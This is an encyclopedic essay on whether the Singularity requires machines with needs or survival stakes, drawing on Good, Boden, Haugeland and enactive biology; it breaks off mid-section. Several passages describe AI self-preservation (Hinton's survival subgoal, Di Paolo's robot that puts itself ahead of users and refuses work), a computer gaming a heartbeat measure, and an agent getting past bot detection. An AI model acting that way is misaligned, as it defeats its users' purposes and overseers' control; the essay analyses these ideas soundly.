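# Does the Singularity require machines with needs, drives or survival stakes?

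## The question, its terms and the five claims inside it

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence and change becomes hard to foresee. The best-known route to it is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build still better ones, at a growing pace. One objection to this forecast, from biology and the philosophy of mind, is that animals are intelligent because they have to find food, keep warm and escape predators. On this view, a machine with nothing to lose will fall short of general intelligence or have no reason to keep improving.

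The 2026 workshop paper *AGI Needs Hunger* holds that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will require "artificial hunger", an internal pressure to secure energy like the one metabolism puts on an animal. Others hold that a system can have goals without such a drive. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that even an "uncaring computer algorithm" that merely follows instructions would count as intelligent if it were good at reaching its goals. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, writes that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" and that being smart is not the same as wanting something.

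The two sides often mean different things by "goal" and "need", and several separate claims shelter under the one slogan about hunger.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician Irving John Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once people had a machine good enough to design an even better one. He thought the important thing would be to give such machines the aim of serving human beings.

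Six years later, Good (1965) made the fuller argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

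Good argues that a machine could design a better one, but he does not explain why it would. He touches on the problem in passing when he mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. He replies that even an egotistical machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment, until it was unrecognizable. This is the only point in the argument where a machine has a motive of its own, and there the motive is an obstacle. Good expected the machine to learn by positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does, but he did not suggest that it would first need a drive such as hunger.

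People have since used "singularity" in several ways. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) describes a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, and a very strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He prefers a moderate sense, in which an intelligence explosion occurs by Good's mechanism, whether or not anything becomes infinite. Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician who popularised the word, considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and without it he foresaw only "a glut of technical riches". A dispute about needs bears mainly on the moderate sense, because an intelligence explosion is a process that someone or something has to keep going.

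People disagree about whether the process has begun. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said "We are now, like, in the singularity". Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter replied in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) that a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, do not change while it runs, and that people still initiate the training and engineering that improve it. They added that an AI model has no body, no needs and no stake in anything.

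### The machines in question

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many unlike domains, including unfamiliar ones. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, uses a definition like this, drawn from earlier ones by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter and by François Chollet. He points out that it leaves open what the system consists of and how it works, so anyone who thinks needs are necessary has to argue for it separately. The evidence from nature is thin because, as Bakshi says, human intelligence is the only general intelligence available for study. The fact that humans have needs does not show that general intelligence requires them.

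In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. It then adjusts itself so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The reward may come from a designer's rule, such as one point for a win, or from people's ratings of the program's output.

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. A language-model agent is a language model set up to carry out a task in many steps. Software runs the model in a loop, lets it use tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and gives it the results of each step before the next.

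### Need, drive, appetite, stake and goal

A need is a condition that a system must keep meeting to go on existing or working. Animals meet many of their needs through homeostasis, which means keeping internal variables such as temperature or energy within a range that lets the system continue.

A drive is an internal state that pushes a system to act and grows stronger as a need goes unmet. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, psychologists for much of the twentieth century thought of a drive as an unpleasant state that makes an animal act, with relief as the reward. An appetite is a drive that the system feels, as people feel hunger.

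A system has a survival stake when its continued existence depends on how well it acts. A goal is just an outcome that a system's behaviour serves to bring about, whether or not the system needs or feels anything. A system pursues a final goal for the goal's own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else.

Five cases pull these notions apart.

| | Need | Drive | Appetite | Survival stake | Goal |
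|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Power, which others supply | No | No | No | A set temperature; disputed |
| Hungry rabbit | Food | Yes | Very probably | Yes | Reaching food |
| AlphaZero | Power, which others supply | No | No | No | Winning; disputed whether it is the program's own |
| Language-model agent with a written task | Power, which others supply | No | No | Hardly | The task; disputed whether it is the agent's own |
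| Robot that must find its own charge | Charge, which it must secure itself | Disputed | No | Disputed | Reaching the charging point |

A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a set value and switches the heating to close the gap. This already counts as purpose on Pinker's account, which explains purpose as control that responds to the difference between a current state and a goal state. The process resembles homeostasis, except that the thermostat regulates the room rather than itself, and it would work just as well in a room nobody could live in. In *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2018) argued that computers have "no needs—and, therefore, no real goals either", and her reasoning also covers the thermostat. The word "real" is important because she denied that an outcome matters to a machine, not that a machine can steer towards one.

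All five notions apply to the rabbit. Cell groups in the hypothalamus, deep in the brain, monitor nutrients, blood salt and temperature, and *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* describes how the same region connects to the systems that act on those readings. After a meal, satiety signals suppress the need for food, then slowly fade until the need takes over again, as *A Bio-inspired Motivational Decision Making System for Social Robots* explains. The same paper notes that curiosity does not seem to respond to any bodily shortage, so even in animals some motives fit the model of need and drive poorly.

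It is less clear what the feeling of hunger contributes. In *To function in the real world, AI needs motivation*, the computational neuroscientist Gaurav Suri discusses *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons that becomes more willing to cross an unpleasant barrier to reach food when it is hungry. Suri finds it hard to imagine that the worm has anything like the rich feeling people report, yet its behaviour changes systematically with its need. He suggests that in humans, too, a deeper neural process produces both the feeling and the action, and that people credit the feeling because it always accompanies the action. If so, a drive could change behaviour without being felt as an appetite.

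DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its only reward was a number at the end of each game for a win, a draw or a loss. That number is not a drive in the sense above, because it does not build up while the program sits idle, and losing a thousand games in a row would not damage the computer. The program does have a goal in Pinker's sense. Whether that goal belongs to AlphaZero or to the people who wrote the scoring rule is the same dispute as the one over the thermostat, though AlphaZero is far more capable.

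Ma and Narayanan imagine a language-model agent that runs on a server, roams the internet, keeps files as its memory and writes its own tools. A cooperative person gives it a task, such as making a certain amount of money in a fixed time. After that, the person only answers its questions and follows its direct instructions, for instance to get past a website's bot detection. The agent might sell code fixes or data processing, compare the returns and expand whichever paid best. Ma and Narayanan stipulate in a footnote that energy and computation cost essentially nothing, so the agent doesn't need the money it is told to make. Riemer and Peter regard even the goal as not the model's own, because it is kept outside the model and the software has to feed it back in on every cycle.

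*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that a data centre's energy consumption does not give such an agent a survival stake, because the consumption belongs to the support system. On its account, the hardware has no interest in the model's survival and, when the power goes off, stops executing instructions rather than dying. A test proposed in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) is whether the wrong words would damage the system that produced them. At present they would not. A model's existence does depend on how well it acts, since companies retire models that perform badly, but people also replace kettles that work badly, so this dependence does not establish a survival stake. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the magazine that a sufficiently intelligent agent will work out for itself that it must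 survive to achieve the goals people gave it, but that would make survival an instrumental goal, not a need.

The hardest case is the robot, which moves about a building on battery power and has to find a charging point before the battery runs out. *Computational Concept of the Psyche* (2026) treats electrical energy as an artificial system's "survival energy", the counterpart of the energy an organism gets from food. On that reading, the falling charge is an unmet need, the signal that sends the robot looking for a charging point is a drive, and the survival stake is that the robot will stop if it doesn't find one in time.

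In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) call a machine a "tin-can" robot if an engineer made and arranged its parts and nothing the robot does produces or repairs them. They call this weak embodiment. In strong embodiment, the system's own activity produces and sustains its materials, control processes and structure, as a living cell does when it regenerates its molecular machinery. Biologists call this continual self-production autopoiesis. Bishop and Nasuto argue that having living parts is not enough for strong embodiment. Nasuto and colleagues built a mobile robot controlled by a culture of rat neurons, and Bishop and Nasuto report that it showed no evidence of independent agency because the neurons merely processed signals for an engineered chassis.

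Feeding a rabbit that has starved to death will not revive it, but recharging a robot with a flat battery will restart it. Rabbits are precarious, meaning that they fall apart unless they keep acting to maintain themselves. The charging robot has a need but is not precarious in this way, and whether it has a survival stake depends on whether "continued existence" means continuing to run or staying intact. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, described to Quanta Magazine an imaginary robot that would be much more like the rabbit. Its skills weaken when it does not practise them, practising can overheat it, and it needs those same skills to restore its temperature and energy.

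### Needs, bodies and consciousness

The tin-can robot has a body but not the kind of needs that Bishop and Nasuto care about. A system can also have an artificial need without a body. In *Metabolic Self-Organization*, Li gave a small language model a finite energy budget that shrinks with every piece of text it generates.

"Body" has two meanings in this debate. Ma and Narayanan define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, and they argue that intelligence doesn't require it. They think intelligence does require grounding, a mechanism that ties symbols consistently to things outside the symbols, and that a digital environment can provide it. Di Paolo says that a machine would need a body before it could care about its survival. By "body" he means an organisation in which the parts depend on each other and on exchanges with the outside, with no guarantee that the arrangement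 will hold. It need not be humanoid. A body in this sense has needs by definition, whereas a wheeled robot could meet Ma and Narayanan's definition without having any.

Consciousness is a further question. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that it is more likely a property of life than of computation. Even if he is right, a machine without life or feeling could still be more intelligent than a human. Chalmers separates intelligence from consciousness by measuring intelligence only by behaviour in the explosion argument. He reasons that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

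Bishop and Nasuto's argument is about consciousness and understanding rather than performance. They revive their earlier thought experiment of a "zombie mouse" that avoids predators, seeks food and finds its way exactly as a real mouse does, yet has no experience and nothing at stake. They use it to show that behaviour does not prove the presence of a mind. But if a creature with nothing at stake could do everything a mouse does, anyone who accepts the example needs some other reason to think that a machine without needs must perform worse than an animal.

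### Five claims under one slogan

"Machines need needs" can mean at least five things.

1. Only a system with needs can have goals of its own.
2. Only a system with needs can tell what is relevant, out of everything it might attend to.
3. Only a system with needs can learn robustly in a changing world.
4. Only a system with needs can make original discoveries.
5. Only systems with needs can keep a process of self-improvement going.

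One can accept the claim about goals and reject the claim about discovery, because a person can choose a problem and a machine can solve it. Boden accepted that AI has "instrumental reasoning", and the conclusions she drew from its lack of needs were about working life and personal relationships. Inman Harvey (2024) says that the AI tools built so far have no agency or motivations of their own, but calls recent advances "astonishing" in the same abstract. Riemer and Peter deny that these systems have any goals or stake, but expect them to outperform nearly everyone at drafting a contract or writing code.

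Other writers focus more on how machines cope with the world than on whether their goals are their own. Suri thinks robots will not manage in the physical world until they have motivation, by which he means a mechanism that selects an action and the right intensity for it, without requiring conscious feeling. AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI* describes a virtual survival test, EVAAA, in which agents regulate four internal variables among predators, obstacles and changing temperatures. A resource that is useless to a satisfied agent becomes useful as one of those variables nears its limit. This is a plausible mechanism for determining relevance, and for learning when outside cues stop being reliable. It has no obvious bearing on a proof in number theory, where the prover's energy reserves do not change which lemma matters. Sheila Macrine (2026),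 in *Beyond the Engine*, credits language models with remarkable reasoning but calls them structurally fragile and says they have no intrinsic stake in their own operation.

The claim about discovery is ambiguous in another way. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) calls an internal drive essential for the open-ended acquisition of knowledge, and bases that drive on a few "core directives" that the system does not acquire itself. The paper compares them with the needs in MicroPsi, a cognitive architecture in which thinking can change goals and priorities but cannot directly influence needs. But its examples of core directives range from securing energy to fulfilling "a base-level programmed purpose". If a programmed purpose is enough, the claim no longer requires machines to have needs, and Ma and Narayanan could accept it without changing their position.

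Whether self-improvement requires a machine with its own drives depends largely on who runs the process. Good wrote in 1959 that the machine "can be put to work", and a company that puts its models to work on their successors supplies the motive itself. The claim that the machine needs drives matters only if the process has to continue after people stop pursuing it.

Each of the five claims has a strong form, "impossible without needs", and a weak form, "easier with needs". A single counterexample would refute the strong form. Testing the weak form requires comparing machines that are alike except that some have needs, and even if those machines clearly did better, the result would not show that needs are necessary. Ma and Narayanan maintain that artificial intelligence is possible without a body, but concede that it will probably arise first in embodied systems because a consistent simulated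 environment is so hard to build. A similar concession about needs would change estimates of when an intelligence explosion is likely and what kind of machine would start it, but not whether one is possible.

Needs might also make some of these things harder. Di Paolo expects that a robot with a real stake in its own upkeep would sometimes decline a task because it was starting to overheat, and ask to do it the next day instead. He used to ask his students at Sussex whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, since it would probably refuse to go to Mars.

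## The argument that only a being with needs can have goals of its own

Several philosophers and biologists argue that only beings with needs have goals of their own. They base this on contrasts like the one between Di Paolo's robot, which could refuse to go to Mars because it would have something of its own to protect, and AlphaZero, which could lose every game it played and be no worse off. Some of them add that nothing can be generally intelligent while all its goals belong to someone else.

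### Haugeland and Boden on machines that do not care

The best-known version of this complaint is the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that computers "don't give a damn". Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* explains that he was writing about attempts to make computers understand ordinary language. Some stories make sense only to a reader who knows what it is to feel guilty, ashamed or embarrassed, and anyone translating such a story into German has to see what is embarrassing about it. Haugeland thought a computer could not see this because it has no sense of a self that an experience could enlarge or diminish.

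A self in this sense can be at risk even when the body is safe. In Pagondiotis and Haugeland's *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a 2006 interview, Haugeland says that people differ from computers because they can choose whether to follow a rule, while a computer cannot refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority. He rejects as "absurd, and even vile" the reply that a person who refuses on grounds of conscience is just following a higher-priority rule. He offers little further argument, only describing responsibility as "standing up and deciding who one is".

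Boden started from psychology. Her 2018 lecture became *Robot says*, an essay for Aeon magazine. Its subtitle states that the obstacle to all-powerful AI "isn't a lack of smarts" but computers' inability to have needs, cravings or desires. She took her list of needs from the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who in 1943 arranged them in five levels: bodily needs, safety, love and belonging, esteem, and self-fulfilment. Boden argued that people share these needs but have widely different goals, and that they accept a goal only in relation to their needs. Her example was a man queuing for a loaf of rye bread. He may be hungry, or he may want to impress a guest with sandwiches, paint a still life, or test the loaf for ergot poisoning. His immediate goal is the same in each case, and it matters to him because of the purpose it serves.

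According to Boden, any goal a computer has is really some person's goal. Taylor (2018), in *AI: lack of goals is a symptom of the problem*, quotes her remark that AlphaGo felt no satisfaction when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, whereas losing to a computer at chess devastated Garry Kasparov. She concluded that people need not fear a robot takeover because robots "certainly won't want to", as quoted in The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025). Harvey similarly concludes that if AI tools have no motives, the people who use them may be entirely to blame for any danger.

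Boden's psychology explains why a loaf of bread can matter to a man in a queue, but it gives much less reason to think that nothing could ever matter to a machine. She wrote that needs belong to "autonomously existing systems", meaning living organisms, and cannot sensibly be ascribed to artefacts. Taylor replied, "Well, why in the world not?" *Meh bots* (2018), a blog post on the lecture, disputes her account of human motives too. It argues that if motives come from social life, a child who somehow grew up alone would have no more of them than a computer has. If they come from how hunger feels, then either the feeling helps to cause behaviour, in which case it is part of nature and machines might have it as well, or it causes nothing and cannot explain why people act. Boden needed a reason why outcomes can be good or bad only for organisms, and a group of biologists and philosophers had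 been working on one for decades.

### How a cell's metabolism makes things good or bad for it

The philosopher Hans Jonas began by contrasting a stone, which continues to exist by keeping the matter it has, with an organism, which must keep replacing its matter or die. The organism therefore needs no particular piece of matter but depends completely on getting more. Jonas took this dependence to be the origin of an organism's concern for its own existence.

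The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the term autopoiesis for the organisation that makes this possible. Reactions inside a cell produce its enzymes and its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes and their raw materials close enough for the reactions to continue. This network of reactions therefore produces its own parts and the boundary that separates it from its surroundings.

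A bacterium's molecules break down and leak away, so it has to keep making new ones, and sugar can supply the energy and materials. In a jar with no bacteria, the same sugar is neither food nor poison. It is food only for a system that would break down without it, and a toxin is likewise bad only for a system it can harm. The cell's own organisation sets the standard for what is good or bad for it, whereas a designer sets the standard for a thermostat. This step is supposed to derive a fact about value from a fact about chemistry.

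In their original theory, Maturana and Varela thought that purpose belonged to an observer's description of a living system and had no place in explaining how the system works. The later enactive approach treats cognition as growing out of an organism's activity in keeping itself going. *Living systems* compares the two approaches on whether living things need to be described in terms of purpose and value. Varela accepted purposes in a 2002 paper with Andreas Weber that drew on Jonas. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *Enactive approach*, caution that the label "autopoietic enactivism" can mislead, because the main enactive ideas extend the original theory and perhaps depart from it.

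Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, made the most important change. Autopoiesis is all or nothing, because a cell either is producing itself or has stopped. If a cell dies when its energy store falls below 10 units, it is exactly as autopoietic at 11 units as at 100, so autopoiesis alone gives it no reason to treat 11 as worse. Di Paolo added adaptivity, the capacity to tell whether a change is moving the system towards or away from the limit of survival, and to reverse dangerous trends. An adaptive cell whose store has dropped from 60 to 40 acts to reverse the drop long before the store reaches 10. Conditions short of death can be better or worse for a cell only if it is adaptive.

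He also found a conflict within autopoiesis. A cell must be open to matter and energy from outside to produce itself, but it must close itself off to remain distinct from its surroundings. Quanta Magazine describes how a cell manages both with a membrane that lets nutrients in while holding the cell together, and with molecular controls that adjust how much gets through. The best compromise changes with what the cell lacks and what is outside it. The arrangement is also precarious, since each process would run down if the others stopped supporting it. Enactive theorists see this constant adjustment as the simplest form of agency, and they think higher cognition develops from it.

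### The argument in four premises

Combining the biology with the claims about computers gives an argument that runs as follows.

1. A goal is a system's own only if the outcome matters to that system.
2. Outcomes matter only to a precarious system that maintains itself.
3. Present computers are not such systems.
4. General intelligence requires goals of one's own.

The first three premises imply that present computers have no goals of their own, and adding the fourth implies that they are not generally intelligent. Hardly anyone named so far relies on all four. Haugeland does not equate the self with a metabolism, and Boden, who said the obstacle was not a lack of smarts, did not need the claim about general intelligence. Jaeger (2023) comes closest to the complete argument in *Why artificial "agents" are not (and won't be) proper agents*, which compares living systems with algorithms to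 judge the prospects of AGI. Jaeger argues that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, while an algorithm has a target function in a computational environment.

One reader of Taylor's post remarked that no human chose to feel hunger, any more than a heat-seeking missile chose to seek heat. If people get their goals from evolution and culture, a machine can't be disqualified for getting its goals from elsewhere. This is a good reply to Boden's point that human goals always explain a computer's goals, but it doesn't answer her other point, that the outcome makes no difference to the computer. Eating does make a difference to people, who suffer if they go without food even though they inherited their hunger.

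A harder objection is that a goal can be a system's own in a more modest way. One reader of *Meh bots* argued that a robot vacuum cleaner's drive to reach a power outlet when its charge is low is exactly analogous to hunger. Another answered that the vacuum cleaner is just a clever arrangement of switches, no different in principle from a thermostat, and that it "wants" things only as a figure of speech. The two readers agree about what the machine does and disagree about what to call it. So even if we accept Boden's use of "own" for goals that matter to their owner, we don't learn what a machine without such goals will be unable to do. *Meh bots* imagines a self-driving car that pursues its goal of avoiding collisions by forcing everyone else off the road, and the car's indifference to the outcome would not make the other drivers any safer.

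Most of the biological part of the argument rests on the claim that outcomes matter only to precarious, self-maintaining systems. This claim has two gaps. One is that depending on something doesn't imply caring about it. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it and draws in the air it burns, and it goes out if either runs short, but nobody thinks wax matters to a flame. Weber and Varela's reading of Jonas requires that an organism value itself, and Barrett questions whether precariousness gives any reason to say that it does.

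Di Paolo can answer that a flame is not adaptive, since it does not detect that it is shrinking and seek more wax. That is a fair answer, but it makes the argument depend on regulation rather than precariousness, and engineers know how to build regulators. He can reply that an engineer chooses the limit a regulator must respect, whereas a cell dies if it crosses its limit. This explains why the standard belongs to the cell, but leaves open whether the cell cares about meeting it. The behaviour of real bacteria further complicates the argument. The biochemist Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot use as food, so at least part of its food-seeking follows a sensor rather than its own state of need.

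The argument also doesn't justify the word "only". Even if precariousness is enough to make things matter, something else might be enough too. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, explain goals and errors by how behaviour is organised. Their main example is a well-known mistake infants make. A baby who has found a toy under one cloth several times will reach for that cloth again, even after watching someone hide the toy under another. On their account, the mistake is a breakdown of coordination among the baby's own goals and ways of acting, and one can identify it without asking whether the baby's life is in danger.

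The easiest premise to defend is that present computers do not maintain themselves. Taylor asks whether programs that evolve by mutation and selection in a digital world have the same basic need to survive as grass does. An enactive theorist can reply that the computer's memory and power supply sustain such programs from outside. When one of them "dies", a value in memory changes and the hardware keeps running as before.

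This defence works for today's machines but gives little support for conclusions about later ones. *Machine wanting* attributes human wanting to a mechanism contained by some kind of neural field. It allows that software could provide the containment virtually, although physical containment may work better and may require new hardware. Di Paolo calls a "free artifact", a machine with something like an animal's freedom, "not inconceivable". Boden's claim that artefacts cannot have needs at all goes well beyond what the biology supports.

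### Whether borrowed goals are enough

Haugeland supports the fourth premise by looking at how science works. Scientists put a theory at risk by stating laws that only some experimental results would fit. He argues that someone who did not care whether the results fitted could not be a scientist, because the effort to resolve conflicts between theory and results drives research. Usually this means solving problems within an accepted framework. When the effort keeps failing, people may have to give up the framework, which the historian Thomas Kuhn called a paradigm shift. Haugeland thinks that facing this possibility takes a deeper kind of responsibility. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) applies the same idea to large language models and argues that care and responsibility are necessary for understanding anything.

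Haugeland shows that somebody in a science has to care when theory and observation conflict, but this doesn't imply that whoever resolves the conflict has to care. The head of a laboratory, worried by an odd measurement, might pass it to a technician who finds physics dull and works only for the pay. The technician could still trace the error to a loose cable. The wages may count as a stake, but they give the technician no information about where the fault is. They only get the work started and keep it going, which a person can do for a machine by starting its program and leaving it running.

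Haugeland's original example of language is open to a similar objection. *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* argues that a system might understand how people's egos are involved in a story without simulating the processes behind that involvement, and that even if it had to simulate them, it could do so without having an ego. Boden would have accepted the second point. She wrote that one computer's apparent anxiety "wasn't real anxiety: the computer couldn't care less", a line quoted in the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Robots won't take over the world because of their lack of emotions*. But if simulated anxiety can serve the same function as real anxiety, intelligence does not require real anxiety.

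A better defence of the premise is that a computer can meet a goal it was given while defeating the goal's purpose. Spivak (2026), in *Who cares about a computation?*, imagines a computer that is in charge of a patient and has been told that success means detecting a heartbeat. The computer could succeed by playing a recording of a heartbeat while the patient dies. Someone who cared about the patient would see at once, even without a better definition of success, that the detected heartbeat no longer showed whether the patient was alive. Spivak argues that no definition covers everything a carer responds to, and that a computer with a borrowed goal has only the definition.

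This is a real weakness of goals given as fixed measures, but a machine can also adopt the purpose behind a measure. A hospital system could model what the staff wanted the heartbeat rule to achieve, recognise that a recording would defeat that purpose, and call a nurse. It would have revised the measure while still serving the staff's goal. Machines would have to be tested to find out whether they can do this reliably. Spivak reports that language models in 2026 do a poor job without constant supervision, but this is one person's experience, and a model might fail to check its work because it doesn't care or because its training rarely rewarded checking.

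Another argument for the fourth premise comes from the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, who argued in 2026 that needs determine what is relevant to a mind. If he is right, borrowed goals would fall short for a reason other than who owns them. By contrast, Ma and Narayanan count survival as one hard goal among others. If the only objection to borrowed goals is that they belong to someone else, the premise looks false, because people use general intelligence every working day on problems their employers chose. Defining intelligence to include choosing one's own ultimate goals would make the premise true by definition, but it would then imply nothing about how well a machine could design chips or prove theorems.

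### Life support, sacrifice and server bills

A mathematician could depend on machines to breathe, clean her blood, feed her and keep her warm, with nurses looking after the machines, and still prove theorems, communicating by moving her eyes. Nothing she did would affect whether she lived, but the theorems would be as much her own project as they were before. So having goals of one's own cannot require a survival stake.

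A defender of the biological view can say that the mathematician's cells still produce themselves, and that the machines have replaced only her organs. That is true, and it preserves the premise about self-maintenance. But metabolism then becomes a background condition that is present in everyone who has goals and does not help explain why she chose number theory over geometry. Boden could say instead that the mathematician still needs company, respect and fulfilment. This is more convincing as psychology, but these are needs in a looser sense, since she would not stop existing without them. A third answer is that she learned to care about things during years of having to look after herself. On that view, needs may be a way of acquiring goals but unnecessary for keeping them, and a defender would have to show that goals cannot be acquired in any other way.

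A prisoner on hunger strike presents the opposite difficulty. The prisoner's body needs food, and the goal directly conflicts with that need. If things matter only because they affect survival, then refusing food to the point of death for a political cause makes no sense, yet few goals are more clearly a person's own.

Haugeland's account handles this case most easily, because the striker is deciding who to be. *Robotics Inspired in the Organism* (Di Paolo, 2010) raises the possibility that habits are autonomous identities of a higher kind, beyond the organism, which might help the biological view as well. A way of life is also precarious, since it lasts only as long as someone keeps living it, and the striker may be harming the body to preserve a life of resistance. Barandiaran and Rama's account also fits, because a goal can have its place in a person's whole organisation of behaviour without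 serving metabolism. But both answers weaken the case against machines. If what is at stake can be a pattern of activity, then whether a machine could have something at stake depends on how its activity is organised, and its lack of a metabolism doesn't settle the question.

A language-model agent might have to earn the rent for its own servers by selling services online. If it misses a payment, the servers shut down. Ma and Narayanan's money-making agent had no use for its earnings, but this one stops running without them. Its files survive the shutdown, though, and anyone who pays the bill can restart it, so it is like the robot with a flat battery. The loss would be permanent if a missed payment also deleted every copy of the model.

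Spivak considers a language model with the same stake. It is responsible for its own servers and will lose its weights for good if it fails. Spivak doubts that tracking the servers' health would be enough, however well the model did it. Their decline would also have to bother the model, and repairing them would have to be an easier way to end the bother than ignoring or switching off the signal. Spivak argues that animals are built this way because those whose signals were wrong or easy to override did not survive. Spivak does not know how to specify such a signal for a machine, but expects somebody to invent one eventually.

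The rent arrangement also lacks the circular organisation of a cell, because the agent's work does not produce its weights. A contract connects the two, and the landlord could remove the deletion clause without changing anything else about the agent. If the landlord removed it for one of two identical copies and told both to earn as much as possible, only the other copy would have a survival stake, but the two would still know the same things and reason equally well. If they later differed in ability, it would be because the threat had changed how one of them learned or behaved, and a different training signal might have caused the same change. The comparison counts against any direct link between having a stake and being intelligent.

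### Why a machine that cared might refuse to work

Di Paolo imagines a robot whose skills fade and which tends to overheat. Its organisation is closer to the circular organisation of a cell than that of a robot that only has to find a charging point. The charging robot has to monitor only one number, and it keeps its abilities indefinitely without doing anything to maintain them. Di Paolo's robot can preserve its abilities only by letting its physical condition worsen, and vice versa, and it has no resting state in which both are safe.

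How far this satisfies the biological theory depends on how the robot stores its skills. If they are files that a program erases a little each day, an engineer can disable the program or restore a backup, so the robot is precarious only as long as its maker allows it to be, like the agent with the deletion clause. If the skills exist only as changes in a material that degrades unless current flows through it, there is no backup to restore. The robot would then resemble an organism in the respect that Di Paolo considers essential, even though it has no cells.

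Such a robot, he told Quanta Magazine, would care about everything it did. It could not simply parrot words, because it would care about what they meant. It would put its own existence ahead of its users' goals. For the same reason, Hinton's idea of survival as a subgoal does not fit the enactive approach, in which a being that cares about anything already cares first about its own survival. According to the magazine, a language model of this kind would sometimes fall silent to save its resources and would not work around the clock for anyone who asked. It might be interested only in eighteenth-century coins, for example, and it would be much less flexible because its way of speaking would reflect its own constitution.

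This makes the fourth premise harder to defend. If general intelligence requires goals of one's own, giving a machine such goals should remove a limit on what it can do. Di Paolo's example instead suggests that the machine would do less of what people ask, and do it less flexibly. An enactive theorist can answer that a tireless tool never had general intelligence, however many kinds of problem it solved. But the forecast of an intelligence explosion depends on machines that solve problems, above all the problem of building better machines, and a tool that never refuses could be more useful for this than a free artifact.

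The prediction of frequent refusals also depends on what the machine needs. Overheating gives Di Paolo's robot a reason to refuse work, but fading skills give it a reason to accept work, and which reason is stronger depends on how fast it heats up and how fast it forgets. An engineer could build a version that runs cool and forgets quickly, and it might often ask for work. Humans have every kind of need on Maslow's list, and most of them work, partly to meet those needs.

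## Whether needs are what tells a mind what is relevant

A machine that never refuses a task still has to work out which facts are relevant to the task. Some philosophers and biologists think a machine without needs will fail at this, whether its goals are its own or someone else's. A hungry animal notices food and ignores most of its surroundings, but they argue that a machine without needs has no reason to notice one thing rather than another.

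### The frame problem

AI researchers met the difficulty in a narrow form in 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to describe actions in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with the rules that painting an object changes its colour and moving an object changes its position. If someone paints an object blue and then moves it to the garden, a program with only these rules cannot conclude that the object is still blue, because the rules leave open whether moving an object also changes its colour. A programmer could add a rule for every property that each action leaves unchanged, but 100 actions and 1,000 properties would require nearly 100,000 such rules. Logicians have since found compact ways to state that things stay as they are unless something changes them, which more or less solves the technical problem.

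Philosophers took up the wider problem of how a reasoner knows what is worth thinking about. Suppose a robot takes a cup from a cupboard. The cup has moved and the teapot has not, but if there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. A robot that knew as much as a person could not check every fact in its memory each time it turned a motor. It could limit itself to the relevant facts, but which facts are relevant depends on the task. The patch of shelf under the cup matters if the robot is cleaning the cupboard but hardly matters if it is making tea. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw a regress, because a machine would have to recognise its context from relevant features, and which features were relevant would depend on some broader context. Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, compared the problem to Hamlet's problem of "when to stop thinking".

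Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, uses chess to show how many possibilities there can be. A game has about 60 turns, with about 30 possible moves at each, which gives 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences. That is more than the number of particles in the universe, and a kitchen is far more complex than a game of chess.

Chess programs play very well without needs. AlphaZero learned which moves to examine more closely using only the results of its own games. If needs are essential for finding what is relevant, it must be because of something that chess lacks.

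### How needs might select what matters

Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012), in *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science*, argued that the whole study of the mind depends on explaining how thinkers find what is relevant, which they called relevance realization. On their account, all relevant things share no single property that a mind could look for. Instead, a mind shifts its effort between competing strategies, such as exploring and exploiting, or concentrating and spreading its attention, as the results come in. A bird feeding in a bush, for example, must keep deciding whether to search the same branch again or try the next bush.

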